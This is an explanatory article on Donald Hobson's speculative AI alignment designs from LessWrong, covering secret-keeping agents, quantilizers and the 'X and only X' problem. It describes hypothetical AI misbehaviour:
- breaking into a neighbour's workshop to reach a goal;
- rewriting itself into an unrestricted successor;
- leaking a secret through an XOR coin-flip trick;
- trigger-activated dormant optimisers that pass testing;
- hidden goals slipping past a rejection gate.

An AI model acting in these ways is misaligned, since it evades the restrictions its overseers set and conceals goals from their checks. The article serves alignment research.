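# Donald Hobson's speculative AI alignment schemes on LessWrong

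## Who Donald Hobson is and what the proposals assume

Donald Hobson is a mathematician who has posted ideas about AI safety on the web forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum since about 2019. Many of the posts concern AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue what people actually want. They typically describe an idealised agent, which is a mathematical definition of how a machine would choose its actions if it had unlimited computing power. Hobson tends to publish these ideas early, with a warning about their quality and a list of known flaws.

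Hobson's LessWrong profile lists an MMath (a master's degree in mathematics) from Cambridge and postgraduate study at Edinburgh, without dates. It groups some of the posts into sequences on neural networks, assorted maths and logical counterfactuals, which are questions about what would follow if some mathematical truth were false. *Logical Counterfactuals and Proposition graphs*, one of the more technical posts, recasts first-order logic so that proving a theorem amounts to finding a path through an infinite maze. LessWrong dates its second part to 31 August 2019. Hobson also lists later posts, including a generalisation of a theorem of Sierpiński and Mazurkiewicz, a response to OpenAI's alignment plan and a question about voting systems.

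Anyone may register on LessWrong and post there on any subject. The Alignment Forum is a smaller site on the same software, restricted to alignment research. Its members post there directly, and their posts also appear on LessWrong. Under a 2021 post, Hobson offered to promote it to the Alignment Forum if a comment encouraged this, and wondered whether that forum was for anything vaguely related to AI "or only the best stuff".

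Three posts from these years hold the most formal of the designs:

- 11 February 2020, on LessWrong: *Intelligence without causality*, an agent design that can take on whatever limits physics places on its behaviour.
- 24 January 2021, on LessWrong: *Policy restrictions and secret keeping AI*, on agents that may choose only from a permitted set of policies, including one whose actions must carry no information about a chosen fact.
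- 30 March 2021, on LessWrong: *Optimization, speculations on the X and only X problem*, on how to tell whether a system that pursues one goal is also pursuing a second.

In the same period Hobson also sketched schemes that take their values from humans or from models of humans.

LessWrong authors often begin a post by saying how much they trust its contents, and Hobson does so bluntly. The March 2021 post is labelled "Speculative. Rambling stream of ideas." The January 2021 post is labelled "Rough draft quality", and Hobson admits in it to having only just come up with the idea, which might repeat someone else's. Hobson titled one entry on a page of shorter notes "Alignment crazy idea". The idea is to let an AI exert influence only through channels that humans built for the purpose, such as the wires and motors of a robot body, and to forbid it to exploit accidents of physics such as electrical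 interference between memory cells. A commenter asked what counts as a channel, and pointed out that viruses are very good at getting into cells. Hobson replied that the idea was still a fuzzy intuition, which gave a clear answer in some cases and no clear answer in many others, and that the aim was to find out whether it could be turned into formal mathematics.

A label of this kind marks the post as a conjecture and leaves readers to check whether the formal definition matches the informal description. It also makes a flaw in the design less embarrassing. Hobson later added a further "big downside" to the secret-keeping post. In a thread about AIs with a stop button, reproduced on the Alignment Forum in *All of Donald Hobson's Comments + Replies*, Hobson appended an edit calling the whole approach "irreparably flawed" and gave a counterexample. The posts received little outside scrutiny,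 however. In LessWrong's archive, the March 2021 post has 10 points and five comments, on a day when the most popular essay reached 597 points, and the February 2020 post has no comments. The absence of a published objection to one of these designs is therefore weak evidence that it works.

### An agent as a utility function, a prior and a search

Most of the designs start from the same model of an agent, which Hobson sets out at the top of *Policy restrictions and secret keeping AI*. The model has a set of possible worlds and a set of actions. The agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it gives the possible worlds before it observes anything. Its *utility function* gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An outcome is a world together with the action the agent takes in it. A *policy* specifies what the agent does, or with what probabilities,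 in every situation. A policy's *expected utility* is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The agent searches the policies available to it and follows the one with the highest expected utility.

Take a machine with the task of painting one car pink, the stock example in LessWrong's *Mild optimization*, a reference page on goal-directed systems that do not push their goals to extremes. Let the utility be 1 if the car is pink by evening and 0 if it is not, so that expected utility is simply the probability of success. Suppose the prior gives 0.7 to a dry day and 0.3 to a wet one, and that the chances of success are these:

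| Policy | Dry day (0.7) | Wet day (0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint outdoors | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.76 |
| Paint in the garage | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Outdoors if dry, garage if wet | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.97 |

The last policy is best if the machine can see the weather. If it has to commit the night before, with no forecast, no physical machine could carry out that policy, because it depends on a fact that is not yet available. Hobson excludes such policies before the search begins, so the machine chooses between the remaining options, at 0.76 and 0.90, and paints in the garage.

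Hobson also considers bounded utilities, which stay within fixed limits. Very improbable worlds then have little influence on the choice of policy. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, changing them in a world of probability 0.001 can shift any policy's expected utility by at most 0.001, so a policy that leads by more than 0.002 keeps its lead. The exception is an agent that has already seen something extremely improbable. Every world that fits its observations had a tiny prior probability, so it must base its choice on those worlds. Hobson states a more general version of the claim and fairly labels it a conjecture.

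Now suppose the machine can also break into a neighbour's heated workshop and paint the car there, with a 0.99 chance of success in any weather. The utility function has no term for the neighbour, so the break-in scores 0.02 more than the best harmless policy and the machine chooses it. If the car's owner considers a break-in five times as bad as a pink car is good, the plan is worth 0.99 − 5 = −4.01 to the owner, against 0.97 for the harmless policy. The machine's calculation leaves out that loss, so the machine would make the same choice if the loss were 5,000 instead of 5. A maximiser will give up any amount of something its utility function omits for any gain, however small, in something it includes.

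A stronger search makes this worse, because a planner that examines every possible plan is sure to come across the workshop, which a weaker one might miss. The argument does require the omitted thing to be in the machine's way or useful to it, since otherwise the machine has no reason to damage it. But once the easy gains are gone, almost any resource can slightly raise the probability of success, for example by providing spare paint or guards for the car. Adding a term for the neighbour rules out this particular plan, but the search can still find plans that damage other things the goal omits.

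### Worlds as programs

Two worlds with hand-picked probabilities are enough for a car. For an agent meant to handle any environment, Hobson uses the *Solomonoff prior*, which *Optimization, speculations on the X and only X problem* describes as all computer programs weighted by complexity. Each program is a hypothesis about how the world produces what the agent observes. A program that is *n* bits long gets a weight of roughly 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. When the agent observes something, the programs that predicted otherwise are ruled out, and the rest keep their relative weights.

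Suppose an agent has seen a thousand zeros in a row. The program "print 0 for ever" fits, and so does "print 0 until step 873,412, then print 1". The second has to contain the number 873,412, which takes about 20 bits to write down, so it carries about a millionth of the weight of the first, and the agent expects another zero. The prior is a formal version of the preference for simple explanations. No algorithm can calculate it exactly, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a program that has so far printed nothing will ever print something.

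*AIXI*, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is an agent that combines a prior of this kind with a perfect search. At each step it receives an observation and a numerical reward. It keeps every program consistent with its whole history and gives shorter programs more weight. It then calculates the expected total future reward of every possible plan and takes the first action of the best one. AIXI is uncomputable because the prior is, so it exists only as a mathematical definition. AIXItl, a computable variant, considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time. Hobson wrote in a comment that AIXI "would be very smart if we had the compute to run it". This is the usual view, though no finite amount of computing would be enough to run AIXI exactly.

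Hobson's own variant replaces the reward with a utility function *U*, and the agent chooses an entire policy at once. The agent in *Intelligence without causality* considers the set *C* of policies that physics allows and picks the policy *S* that maximizes the sum of *w*(*h*) × *U*(*h* ∩ *S*) over models *h* of the universe. The weight *w*(*h*) is larger for simpler models, and *h* ∩ *S* stands for what can happen if the model and the policy both hold. Hobson notes that the search covers an exponentially larger space than AIXI's.

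Designing around an impossible machine with unlimited computing power separates two kinds of failure. If a design goes wrong even on that machine, the fault lies in the goal or in the rule for choosing, and faster hardware or better engineering will not fix it. A design that behaves well in the ideal case may still fail once a real machine has to approximate it.

### Stopping short of the maximum

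If strong maximisation causes the trouble, the obvious remedy is *mild optimisation*, which covers designs that pursue a goal without pushing it to the extreme. The oldest idea of this sort is *satisficing*, which means accepting anything above a threshold.

It can fail in two ways, depending on where the threshold goes. The threshold can go in the utility function, as in the car example, where a second pink car adds no utility. But the machine is never quite certain of success. According to LessWrong, a plan with a 0.9999 chance of producing one pink car still ranks above a plan with a 0.999 chance, so if turning all reachable matter into pink cars makes it very slightly more probable that at least one car is pink, that plan maximises expected utility.

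Another option is to put the threshold on expected utility itself and let the machine follow any policy that scores at least 0.95. The mild weather-watching policy passes at 0.97, but so does the break-in at 0.99, and the rule doesn't favour either. The rule also allows the machine to build a maximiser and hand over the job, which would easily clear the threshold and may well be the least work. Stuart Armstrong raised this worry in a 2011 LessWrong post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. "Want" is too strong for this simple rule, which gives the machine no preference among the passing policies, but that is still a problem because so many of them are extreme.

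A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor described on LessWrong in 2015, picks at random from the best fraction of a trusted distribution of actions. The trusted distribution might be the actions a competent person would take if given the same job. The quantilizer ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q* of the probability (the top 1%, say), and draws one action from that slice in proportion to its original probability.

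This yields a guarantee about harms that nobody thought to write down. Let *p*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the trusted distribution. The quantilizer discards everything outside the slice and scales up what is left by 1/*q*, so it takes action *a* with probability at most *p*(*a*)/*q*. Now let *c*(*a*) be the cost of the action, on any measure at all so long as it is never negative. Multiplying each cost by its probability and adding up gives

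expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost under the trusted distribution.

Suppose the trusted distribution consists of 1,000 equally likely plans, of which 999 are harmless and one does 100 units of damage. Its expected damage is 0.1 units. Suppose also that the damaging plan scores highest, as in the break-in case. A maximiser always chooses that plan and does 100 units of damage. A quantilizer with *q* = 10% draws at random from the 100 best plans, so it has a 1% chance of choosing the damaging one. Its expected damage is 1 unit, ten times that of the trusted distribution. At *q* = 0.1%, the quantilizer can draw only the top plan, which makes it a maximiser.

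The same inequality limits how often a quantilizer adopts the plan of building a maximiser. If the trusted distribution gives that plan a probability of one in a million, a quantilizer with *q* = 1% adopts it at most once in ten thousand draws. LessWrong treats this as the important advance over satisficing. But the guarantee is useful only if somebody can supply a trusted distribution whose expected harm is still small after multiplying by 1/*q*. The guarantee also weakens over a series of choices. A quantilizer that makes three separate draws at *q* = 10% can make a particular sequence of three actions up to 1,000 times as probable as under the trusted distribution. And if very good outcomes are rare enough under that distribution, the quantilizer will mostly miss them, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants a machine to do what people cannot. Hobson's designs mostly keep the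 maximiser and change either the set of policies it may choose from or the source of its utility function.

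## Agents that may choose only from permitted policies

Physics already restricts what a maximiser can do. A machine cannot answer a message that has not arrived, and two halves of a machine on different continents cannot instantly share what they observe. In *Intelligence without causality*, Hobson collects these limits into a single object, separate from the rest of the agent. A designer can then add further limits to it.

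Hobson first drops the distinction between inputs and outputs. An *aput*, a word coined for the post, is any correlation that the laws of physics enforce between the AI's algorithm and some part of the outside world. Camera pixels and motor commands are both aputs. Each aput is one bit, so the interaction between the world and an agent with *n* aputs is a string of *n* zeros and ones. The agent is the set *S* of such strings compatible with its program.

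The idea is easiest to understand alongside Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Causal Universes* (2012), which Hobson expects readers to know. Yudkowsky imagines a universe with time travel in which history never changes. A computer can't compute such a universe forwards, because events at 8 pm depend on a traveller who sets out at 9 pm, and events at 9 pm depend on those at 8 pm. It can instead list every conceivable history as a string of bits and delete the ones that break the rules. For a toy universe of 16 cells and three clock ticks, each history is 48 bits long, so there are about 281 trillion candidates. Hobson's agent is one more such rule, which deletes any history in which the AI's bits form a string outside *S*.

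Time first enters the setup through *C*, the collection of sets that a physically possible machine could implement. As before, the agent is the *S* in *C* with the highest total of *w*(*h*) × *U*(*h* ∩ *S*). Each model *h* is now the set of strings it allows, and *h* ∩ *S* contains the strings that remain possible once the agent is in place. The weight *w*(*h*) halves with each extra state in the smallest Turing machine (an idealised simple computer) that recognises the strings in *h*.

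If an agent has one input bit and one output bit, the possible strings are 00, 01, 10 and 11, with the input written first. This set has 16 subsets.

| Constraint on *S* | What is left | Number of sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | Every subset | 16 |
| At most one output per input | For each input: output 0, output 1, or no consistent history | 9 |
| Causality (exactly one output per input) | Always 0, always 1, copy the input, flip the input | 4 |
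| Reversibility | Copy, flip | 2 |

An ordinary computer can choose from the four causal sets. A reversible computer with nowhere to dump information can only copy or flip its input, because its input must be recoverable from its output. The nine sets are available to a machine that can create a contradiction and so prevent a history from happening. Suppose an input of 1 means rain and an output of 1 means painting the car in the garage. The set {00} then describes a machine that paints outdoors on a dry day and is incompatible with rain. If a model of the universe leaves the weather open, only the dry history survives, so the machine gets good weather. The empty set, also among the nine, describes an agent that is compatible with no history in which it runs. Hobson remarks that physics may not guarantee an AI's existence anyway, because if a world where nobody switches it on is consistent,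 the AI cannot prevent that world.

Hobson extends this to longer interactions by splitting the aputs into blocks of inputs and outputs, so that *C* can let an output depend on earlier inputs but not on later ones. For a quantum computer, *C* contains what unitary matrices (the transformations such a computer can perform) produce. *C* depends on the physics available to the machine, so it is still causal if the universe contains time loops that the AI cannot access. In a later comment on someone else's design, Hobson objected to building "the structure of time" into the agent when time is "a contingency of physics".

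Limiting an agent to physically possible policies is a tidy way to describe it, but doesn't make it safer. For example, breaking into a neighbour's workshop is physically possible, so the filter permits it.

### A secret the AI may know but not use

In *Policy restrictions and secret keeping AI*, Hobson returns to ordinary policies and adds a second filter, which the designer chooses. The AI discards policies that physics rules out and any that fail the designer's test, then follows the best of the rest.

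Hobson's test concerns a secret *s*, some fact that varies from world to world, such as a password. A policy passes if, for every action *a*,

Pr(*a* | *s* = *t*) is the same for every possible value *t* of the secret.

The actions and the secret then have zero *mutual information*, which measures in bits how much you learn about one quantity by learning another. Someone who starts with the AI's own prior and sees only its actions will never learn anything about the secret, but this may not hold if either condition fails.

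The formula in the post mistakenly holds the AI's *expected utility* constant across values of the secret, whereas Hobson's explanation in words is about the AI's actions. Suppose the secret is the three-digit combination of a door lock, and utility is 1 if the AI opens the door and 0 otherwise. An AI that types the correct combination in every world always has an expected utility of 1, so the formula permits it. An AI that always types 000 reveals nothing about the combination, but the formula rejects it because its expected utility is 1 when the combination is 000 and 0 otherwise. The version in words gets both cases right, so it is the one worth examining.

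Under that version, the AI cannot use a password even if it watches someone type it. Hobson adds that if the password is likely to be the name of the owner's dog, the AI will act as if it did not know the dog's name either. The restriction also prevents the AI from reliably calling the dog by name, because it would then say "Rex" more often in worlds where the password is "Rex", which would leak information about the password.

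Hobson also proposes more ambitious secrets. If the secret is a detailed understanding of network protocols, the AI cannot hack. Keeping the human genome secret would rule out a lot of biochemistry, and keeping human psychology secret would rule out brainwashing. The approach is attractive because nobody has to list the harmful actions, only the knowledge they depend on. But the prior must then contain worlds with other protocols, other genomes or other human minds, in definite proportions, and the AI must behave the same way in all of them. Hiding a password can also hide the dog's name, so it is hard to guess how much else would be hidden along with human psychology.

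### The burglar and the lock

Hobson illustrates this with the door lock. In every world of the prior, a burglar tries the combinations from 0 up to 500, stops once the door opens, and gives up if none works. A burglar in the house therefore means the combination is 500 or lower. An AI that called the police only when it saw an intruder would reveal which half of the range the combination is in, so it has to ignore the burglar.

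The remedy is to add worlds where the burglar instead starts at 999 and works down to 501, and to make the two kinds of burglar equally likely. The first kind gets in only if the combination is 500 or lower, and the second only if it is higher. The chance of a break-in is then one half for every combination, so the AI may act on what it sees.

The balance has to be exact, however. Suppose 60% of burglars count up and 40% count down, so that a break-in has probability 0.6 if the combination is low and 0.4 if it is high. An AI that has not seen the combination can choose only how often to call when there is a burglar and how often to call when there is none. Its total probability of calling is the same for low and high combinations only if those two rates are equal, so it must ignore the burglar, as before. A split of 50.1 to 49.9 would have the same effect. An AI that *has* seen the combination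 can do better. It can report every burglar and also raise a false alarm in a third of the houses that have a high combination and no burglar, which makes the total probability 0.6 for both low and high combinations.

Even with the extra burglar, the timing of the AI's report can also leak information about the combination. A burglar who counts up gets in on the 38th attempt only if the combination is 37, and one who counts down does so only if it is 962, so a prompt call to the police would narrow a thousand combinations to two. To avoid this, the AI would have to wait until any burglar must have finished, and then report the break-in without mentioning when it happened or which way the burglar was counting.

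### Strange worlds and improbable ones

The burglar causes trouble because the prior is too narrow, but a prior can also be too wide. For example, the secret might be the design of the latest superweapon, and most worlds in the prior might be *flatlands*, where physics is completely different and superweapons work on other principles. Any sign that the AI understands ordinary physics would then be evidence that the world is not a flatland, and hence evidence about the weapon. Hobson concludes that the AI can show no knowledge of basic physics.

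The AI needs one pattern of actions that it can follow whatever the secret is, and it picks the pattern with the highest expected utility across the whole prior. When most worlds are flat, the best pattern suits flatlands, and an AI in an ordinary world has to act as if it were in one. If only one world in a billion were flat, an AI in a flatland would instead act as if it were in ordinary space. This would be useless there but would barely lower expected utility.

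A very improbable value of the secret can restrict the AI as much as a common one if the AI cannot recognise it. Hobson does not discuss this, but the lock example shows it. Suppose the two burglars remain equally likely, but the secret has one more possible value, with a probability of one in a billion, in which the lock is broken and any combination opens it. In that case the burglar always gets in. If the AI cannot tell a broken lock from a working one, it must call the police equally often with and without a burglar in the house, because no other policy gives the same total for a break-in chance of one half and a break-in chance of one. The AI is then useless as a burglar alarm even when the lock works. With bounded utilities, very improbable worlds ordinarily have little effect on the choice of policy, but this stops being true once the designer adds the filter.

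Allowing the AI to leak a small amount of information would help. A limit of a thousandth of a bit would permit an AI that calls the police exactly when there is a burglar inside, because this reveals only about a billionth of a bit about the broken lock. But the same limit would also permit an AI that publishes the full combination one time in ten thousand and otherwise keeps quiet, since a combination contains about ten bits. That risk may be tolerable for a door, but it is much less so for a superweapon.

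### Successors and coin flips

The filter applies only to the AI's own actions, which leaves a large gap. Hobson writes that an AI able to rewrite itself will turn itself into one that does not yet know the secret, can learn it, and has no duty to keep it. Writing that program reveals nothing, because the AI writes the same program whatever the combination is. The rewrite also greatly improves its chance of opening the door. With one attempt, a secret-keeping AI succeeds at most one time in a thousand, while a successor that reads the combination off a note succeeds almost every time. The only exception Hobson mentions is a secret about programming, which might stop the AI from writing the successor.

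Satisficers have the same weakness when they can hand the job to a maximiser. Hobson later pointed it out in agents whose goals cover only a limited period, since they have no reason to give their successors the same limit. He offers no fix for the secret-keeping version. One could count everything a successor does as the AI's own action, but that requires defining "successor", and an AI that leaves helpful notes for a human programmer would be a hard case.

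Hobson added another "big downside" in an edit, this one in the definition itself. In the example, the secret is one bit. The AI flips a coin in public, then writes down the XOR of the secret and the coin flip, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ.

| Secret | Coin | AI writes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Whether the secret is 0 or 1, the AI writes 0 half the time and 1 half the time. Its action therefore has no mutual information with the secret, and the policy is permitted. But anyone who saw the coin flip can XOR it with the written bit to recover the secret. This is a one-time pad with the coin flip as the key, and the key is visible to others. The guarantee that observers learn nothing holds only for those who see nothing but the AI's actions. The AI must not also write down the coin flip, because its actions together would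 then reveal the secret.

The trick also works for longer secrets. If the combination is 472 and a public random number is 815, the AI adds the two, drops the thousands digit and writes 287. Hobson points out that a source of randomness on the input and an XOR on the output are enough to turn any secret-keeping AI back into a normal one. The burglar and flatlands problems make the AI less useful, and a better prior might fix them. This flaw is more serious because the coin removes almost all of the restriction's effect on any AI that stands to gain from sharing the secret.

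### Two repairs

Hobson's first repair is to choose a secret with no history. The designer takes a very wide set of worlds, perhaps all computable ones, and adjusts the prior so that every value of the secret is equally likely. In the real world, a quantum random number sets the secret. Anything people then change based on that number becomes "semi-invisible" to the AI. If they lock the number in a vault or delete it, the AI acts like an ordinary maximiser.

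Using a random number solves the dog problem, because nobody chose the password, and the flatlands problem, because the number doesn't depend on whether the world is flat or round. It helps less with the burglar, whose success still depends on the combination once the random number has set it. It also rules out the ambitious uses, because nobody can set human psychology or the genome with a quantum random number. Successors and coin flips remain as much of a problem as before.

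Hobson's second suggested repair is to require that the output carry no information about the secret "even when conditioned on an arbitrary function of the input". This correctly rules out the XOR policy, because the coin flip is part of the input, and an observer who knows how the coin landed can work out the secret from the written bit.

Hobson leaves the suggestion at one sentence and does not check what else it forbids. Read literally, it forbids nearly everything. Suppose the AI has seen the secret bit and whether it is raining (1) or dry (0), and that all four combinations can occur. "Arbitrary function" includes the XOR of the secret and the weather. When the XOR is 0, either the secret is 0 and it is dry, or the secret is 1 and it is raining. Given that XOR, an AI that reports rain would reveal that the secret is 1. It must therefore behave the same way in both cases, and likewise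 in the two cases where the XOR is 1. Conditioning on the weather alone shows that it must also behave the same way whichever value the secret has. Together, these conditions require the AI to do the same thing, or choose among actions with the same probabilities, for all four inputs.

The same argument applies to any two inputs that contain different values of the secret. Some function singles out that pair, and the AI must behave the same way on both. It must also behave the same way on two inputs with the same value, because each must match a third input with a different value. An AI that has seen the secret must therefore behave the same way on every input. If its inputs carry no information about the secret, there is nothing to protect and any behaviour is permitted.

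A narrower condition would allow only functions of inputs that do not contain the secret, such as the coin and the weather. That blocks the XOR trick and permits weather reports. It also includes the original test, because a constant counts as a function and conditioning on a constant changes nothing. If every burglar counts up from 0, the AI still has to ignore the burglar. But the designer would need a way to separate the secret from everything else the AI sees, which is most of the problem when the secret is a password in a video of someone typing.

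### Replies

The comments under *Policy restrictions and secret keeping AI* did not address any of this. A reader asked whether Hobson really meant to write "secrete" rather than "secret". Hobson thanked the reader and corrected it, but a further comment pointed out that the misspelling still appeared about ten times.

A commenter on a different post, *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021), linked to Hobson's design as the direction to look in for anyone whose AI is safe as long as it does not know some fact X. The post concerns AIs that learn to predict what a human would say because this is easier than learning to answer honestly. Keeping the AI ignorant of humans might prevent that, but the post argues against the approach, partly because a fixed set of facts is hard to hide from a system that keeps getting more capable.

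The reply recast the proposal as a training procedure in which an adversary tries to extract X from a model's intermediate states, and training continues until the adversary fails. This is stricter than Hobson's filter, which restricts only what the AI does and lets it know the secret internally. It also requires an adversary that does not already know X. That is easy to arrange when X is a random password, but not when X is "what humans are like", since nobody can repeat the whole training process in worlds where humans are different. One could instead train the adversary to answer questions about humans, but it might learn the answers itself instead of extracting them from the model. Limiting the adversary's time or computing power would make that harder, but the model might then learn about humans anyway and hide the knowledge well enough to get past a weak adversary.

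## Optimising one thing and nothing else

A secret-keeping AI must act as if it did not know some fact. In *Optimization, speculations on the X and only X problem*, Hobson considers an AI that must instead act as if its only goal were the one its designers intended.

Hobson's clearest example of the danger, in a comment under the post, is an AI asked for a formal proof of the Collatz conjecture that a computer can check line by line. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by one when odd. If one valid proof exists, so do countless others, because a proof stays valid when someone adds irrelevant but correct steps. Hobson thinks some of these proofs would be dangerous. One might contain the code of a paperclip maximiser, the stock example of an AI that turns everything it can into paperclips, and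 exploit a flaw in computers or people to get that code running. An AI with a second goal could choose that proof and still meet the request for a valid one.

Hobson expects it to be safe to choose either the alphabetically first proof in ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, or a random proof from all those shorter than a terabyte. A rough calculation supports the random choice. Suppose a harmful program consists of 10,000 particular bits, and the padding in a typical long proof is close to random. A terabyte has about 2⁴³ places where the program could start, so the chance that it appears anywhere is at most about 2⁻⁹⁹⁵⁷. This would matter only if there were an astronomical number of different harmful programs. The alphabetical rule needs a limit on length, because otherwise there may be no first proof in strict dictionary order. Each time an alphabetically early line is repeated at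 the start of a proof, the proof can move earlier in the order.

Eliezer Yudkowsky named and described the problem in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, a critique of a plan by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. His example of X is a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. A developer can run the program, check that it works and count the moves, so X is easy to train for. But the program might also manipulate the computer's memory to emit mobile phone signals. No comparably simple score shows that a program was optimised for X and for no hidden Y. Yudkowsky thought it very plausible that difficulties of this kind would add two years to a careful team's work. Christiano replied that training for X optimises the agent only for X, but is liable to produce an agent that itself optimises for Y.

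### Two measures of an optimiser

To define a system that optimises only for X, Hobson first needs a way to tell whether a system optimises for anything. His preferred measure is an *odds ratio* between two explanations of a program's behaviour. The first is that the program is an optimiser built like AIXItl with some utility function, where simpler utility functions have more weight. The second is that it could be any computer program, weighted by the Solomonoff prior. The more probable the behaviour is under the first explanation relative to the second, the more the program counts as an optimiser.

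The difference comes mostly from description length. The optimiser explanation includes the search machinery from the start and has to specify only a goal, while the other explanation has to specify both. If the machinery takes 1,000 bits to write down, the optimiser explanation can be at most 1,000 bits shorter. There is also a limit on how much longer it can be, because an optimiser can have the goal of matching the output of any given program. If "match the output of" takes 50 bits, the optimiser explanation can be at most 50 bits longer. Hobson notes both limits but gives no figures. If the real figures are similar to these, the measure can provide much stronger evidence for optimisation than against it.

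The alternative is a *weighted reward*. Here one runs the program in every computable environment that gives out rewards, and averages the results, with more weight on simpler environments. Hobson compares the two measures on four programs:

| Program | Odds ratio | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always print 0 | Not an optimiser | Depends on how the environments are weighted |
| Always print 1 | Nearly the same as always printing 0 | May differ greatly from always printing 0 |
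| Dormant: act like AIXI if the input starts with a certain long random string, otherwise print 0 | Largely an optimiser | Nearly the same as always printing 0 |
| Active: act like AIXI unless the input starts with that string | Nearly the same as the dormant program | Nearly the same as AIXI |

The two constant programs show how arbitrary the weighted reward can be. An environment that rewards every 1 is very simple, and Hobson supposes it might have 5% of the total weight. If the environment that rewards every 0 has only 1%, and neither program gets any reward elsewhere, printing 1 counts as five times as much optimisation as printing 0. The weights depend on the programming language used to measure simplicity. Under the odds ratio, however, swapping the digits changes both explanations by about the same amount.

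The random string has a similar effect. Both explanations must include it, so it cancels out of the odds ratio. Beyond the string, the any-program explanation has to describe AIXI's behaviour, while the optimiser explanation only has to describe printing zeros, which is far shorter. The weighted reward differs greatly between the dormant and active programs because few environments begin with that string. If it is 100 bits long, those environments have a total weight of roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰.

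For safety, the odds ratio is the better measure of the dormant program, because anyone who knows the string can activate it. But calculating the ratio requires the program's response to every possible input. A tester who didn't know the string would see only zeros, and a ratio calculated from those results would put the program in the same class as "always print 0". Trying every possible string, at a billion a second, would take tens of trillions of years. The odds ratio therefore defines an optimiser but is not a very practical way to test for one.

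### The low-X rejection gate

Hobson's idea for "X and only X" is to subtract the pursuit of X and see whether any optimisation is left over. The construction puts an arbitrary program *T* behind a gate:

1. *T* proposes an action.
2. The gate calculates how good the action is for X, by its expected utility.
3. If the action is among the *m* best possible actions for X, the system takes it.
4. If not, the gate rejects the action and *T* tries again.

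A system is an X-and-only-X optimiser if, after accounting for its pursuit of X, an arbitrary program behind the gate explains its behaviour better than an optimiser for some other goal Y does. This comparison uses the same odds ratio as before.

In Hobson's example, *m* is a million. One system always chooses whichever of the million best actions contains the most zeros when written as a string of bits. Hobson counts it as an X-and-only-X optimiser because *T* can be a trivial program that goes through all possible strings, starting with those full of zeros. Another system chooses whichever of the million will lead to the most paperclips, so *T* has to predict how each action will affect the world. This *T* is a long program if written from scratch, but it can be described very briefly as an optimiser that maximises paperclips, so the system does not qualify.

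The zero-picker is a closer case than Hobson's description implies, because "as many zeros as possible" is also a goal, and a short one. With the figures used above, the any-program explanation has an advantage of at most 50 bits, and it might have none.

A choice among a million options amounts to about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million, so the gate limits a hidden goal's influence on each choice to about 20 bits. Within that limit, an optimiser for Y can obtain with certainty something that a random pick from the same list would produce only one time in a million. Reducing *m* to 1,000 leaves 10 bits, and reducing it to 1 leaves none. However, the bits add up over repeated choices. Over 400 separate actions, a hidden goal could determine nearly 8,000 bits, enough to encode a program of about one kilobyte.

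The same 20 bits also limit how quickly the goal can be detected. A single choice is at most a million times more probable if *T* optimises for Y than if *T* picks at random. If Y takes 50 bits to specify, its prior weight is about 2⁻⁵⁰, so one choice is far too little evidence for it. Three choices could provide enough, but the hidden goal would already have determined three actions.

The gate does not work directly on the Collatz example, because every valid proof is equally good for X, so the gate cannot pick out the million best. If it passed all valid proofs under a terabyte, it could leave trillions of bits open to influence from a hidden goal. The designer would have to break the ties, for example by alphabetical order, which leads back to Hobson's own suggestion.

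In a 2025 comment, Hobson returned to proof search as an example of AI that is powerful without running out of control or resisting correction. His example combined a proof checker with an extremely fast algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a long list of simple conditions. Such an algorithm could also find the alphabetically first proof of a given length, though Hobson does not describe this. One first asks whether any valid proof of that length starts with 0. If so, the first bit is 0, and otherwise it is 1. One then repeats this for each later bit, keeping the bits already found. Each question has only one correct answer, so a solver that always answers correctly has no choices it could use to pursue a second goal.

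If *T* picks uniformly at random from the million best actions, the system is a quantilizer whose trusted distribution gives every possible action the same probability. That removes the hidden goal but makes the quantilizer's guarantee useless. If an action is a string of 1,000 bits, a million actions are about 2⁻⁹⁸⁰ of the total, so the expected harm can be up to 2⁹⁸⁰ times that of a random string. The gate also doesn't make X any safer to pursue. In the car example, where the goal leaves out the neighbour, the million best plans for a pink car might all involve breaking into the workshop, and the gate would reject the harmless plans for not being good enough.

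Hobson gives two caveats. First, the result depends on the prior over goals, so the paperclip system fails the test only if paperclips are a prominent enough goal in that prior, which Hobson presumes they are. Second, the formal set of optimisers includes only goals that are functions of what the AI observes. An AI whose goal is real paperclips would make one rather than show its own camera a picture of one, and no simple function of the camera image captures that preference. Hobson writes that anyone with a formal definition of agents with goals about the world could add them to the set, and do the same for agents with other decision theories or limited computing power. Without that definition, the test may miss the kind of hidden goal that people worry about most.

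### How far one goal is from another

In an exchange with Hobson under the post, the only other commenter called "X and only X" a promising concept but suggested that a system that tries only to do X should perhaps still do so after small modifications. Hobson's definition seems to allow a highly competent general intelligence with a slot for a goal and a pointer to X in that slot. The commenter found it counterintuitive to call this program an X-and-only-X optimiser, because it is very close to one that pursues the opposite of X or some unrelated Y.

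Hobson replied that "the actual program you run should optimize only for X", and that the definition did not use similarity between programs. Similarity also depends on the programming language. The program "if true, do x, otherwise do y" differs by one word from a program that does y. If distance is the number of edits, then layers of interpreters, error correction or homomorphic encryption (which computes on data without decrypting it) can change the distance between the same two behaviours.

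The commenter answered that the distance matters because it indicates how an agent will change as it learns. The relevant measure would be how much learning it takes to get from one program to another. The if-true program is an odd case by that measure, since someone has already developed both x and y but uses only one of them. The commenter worried that learning to pursue X competently might involve nearly all the learning needed to pursue Y.

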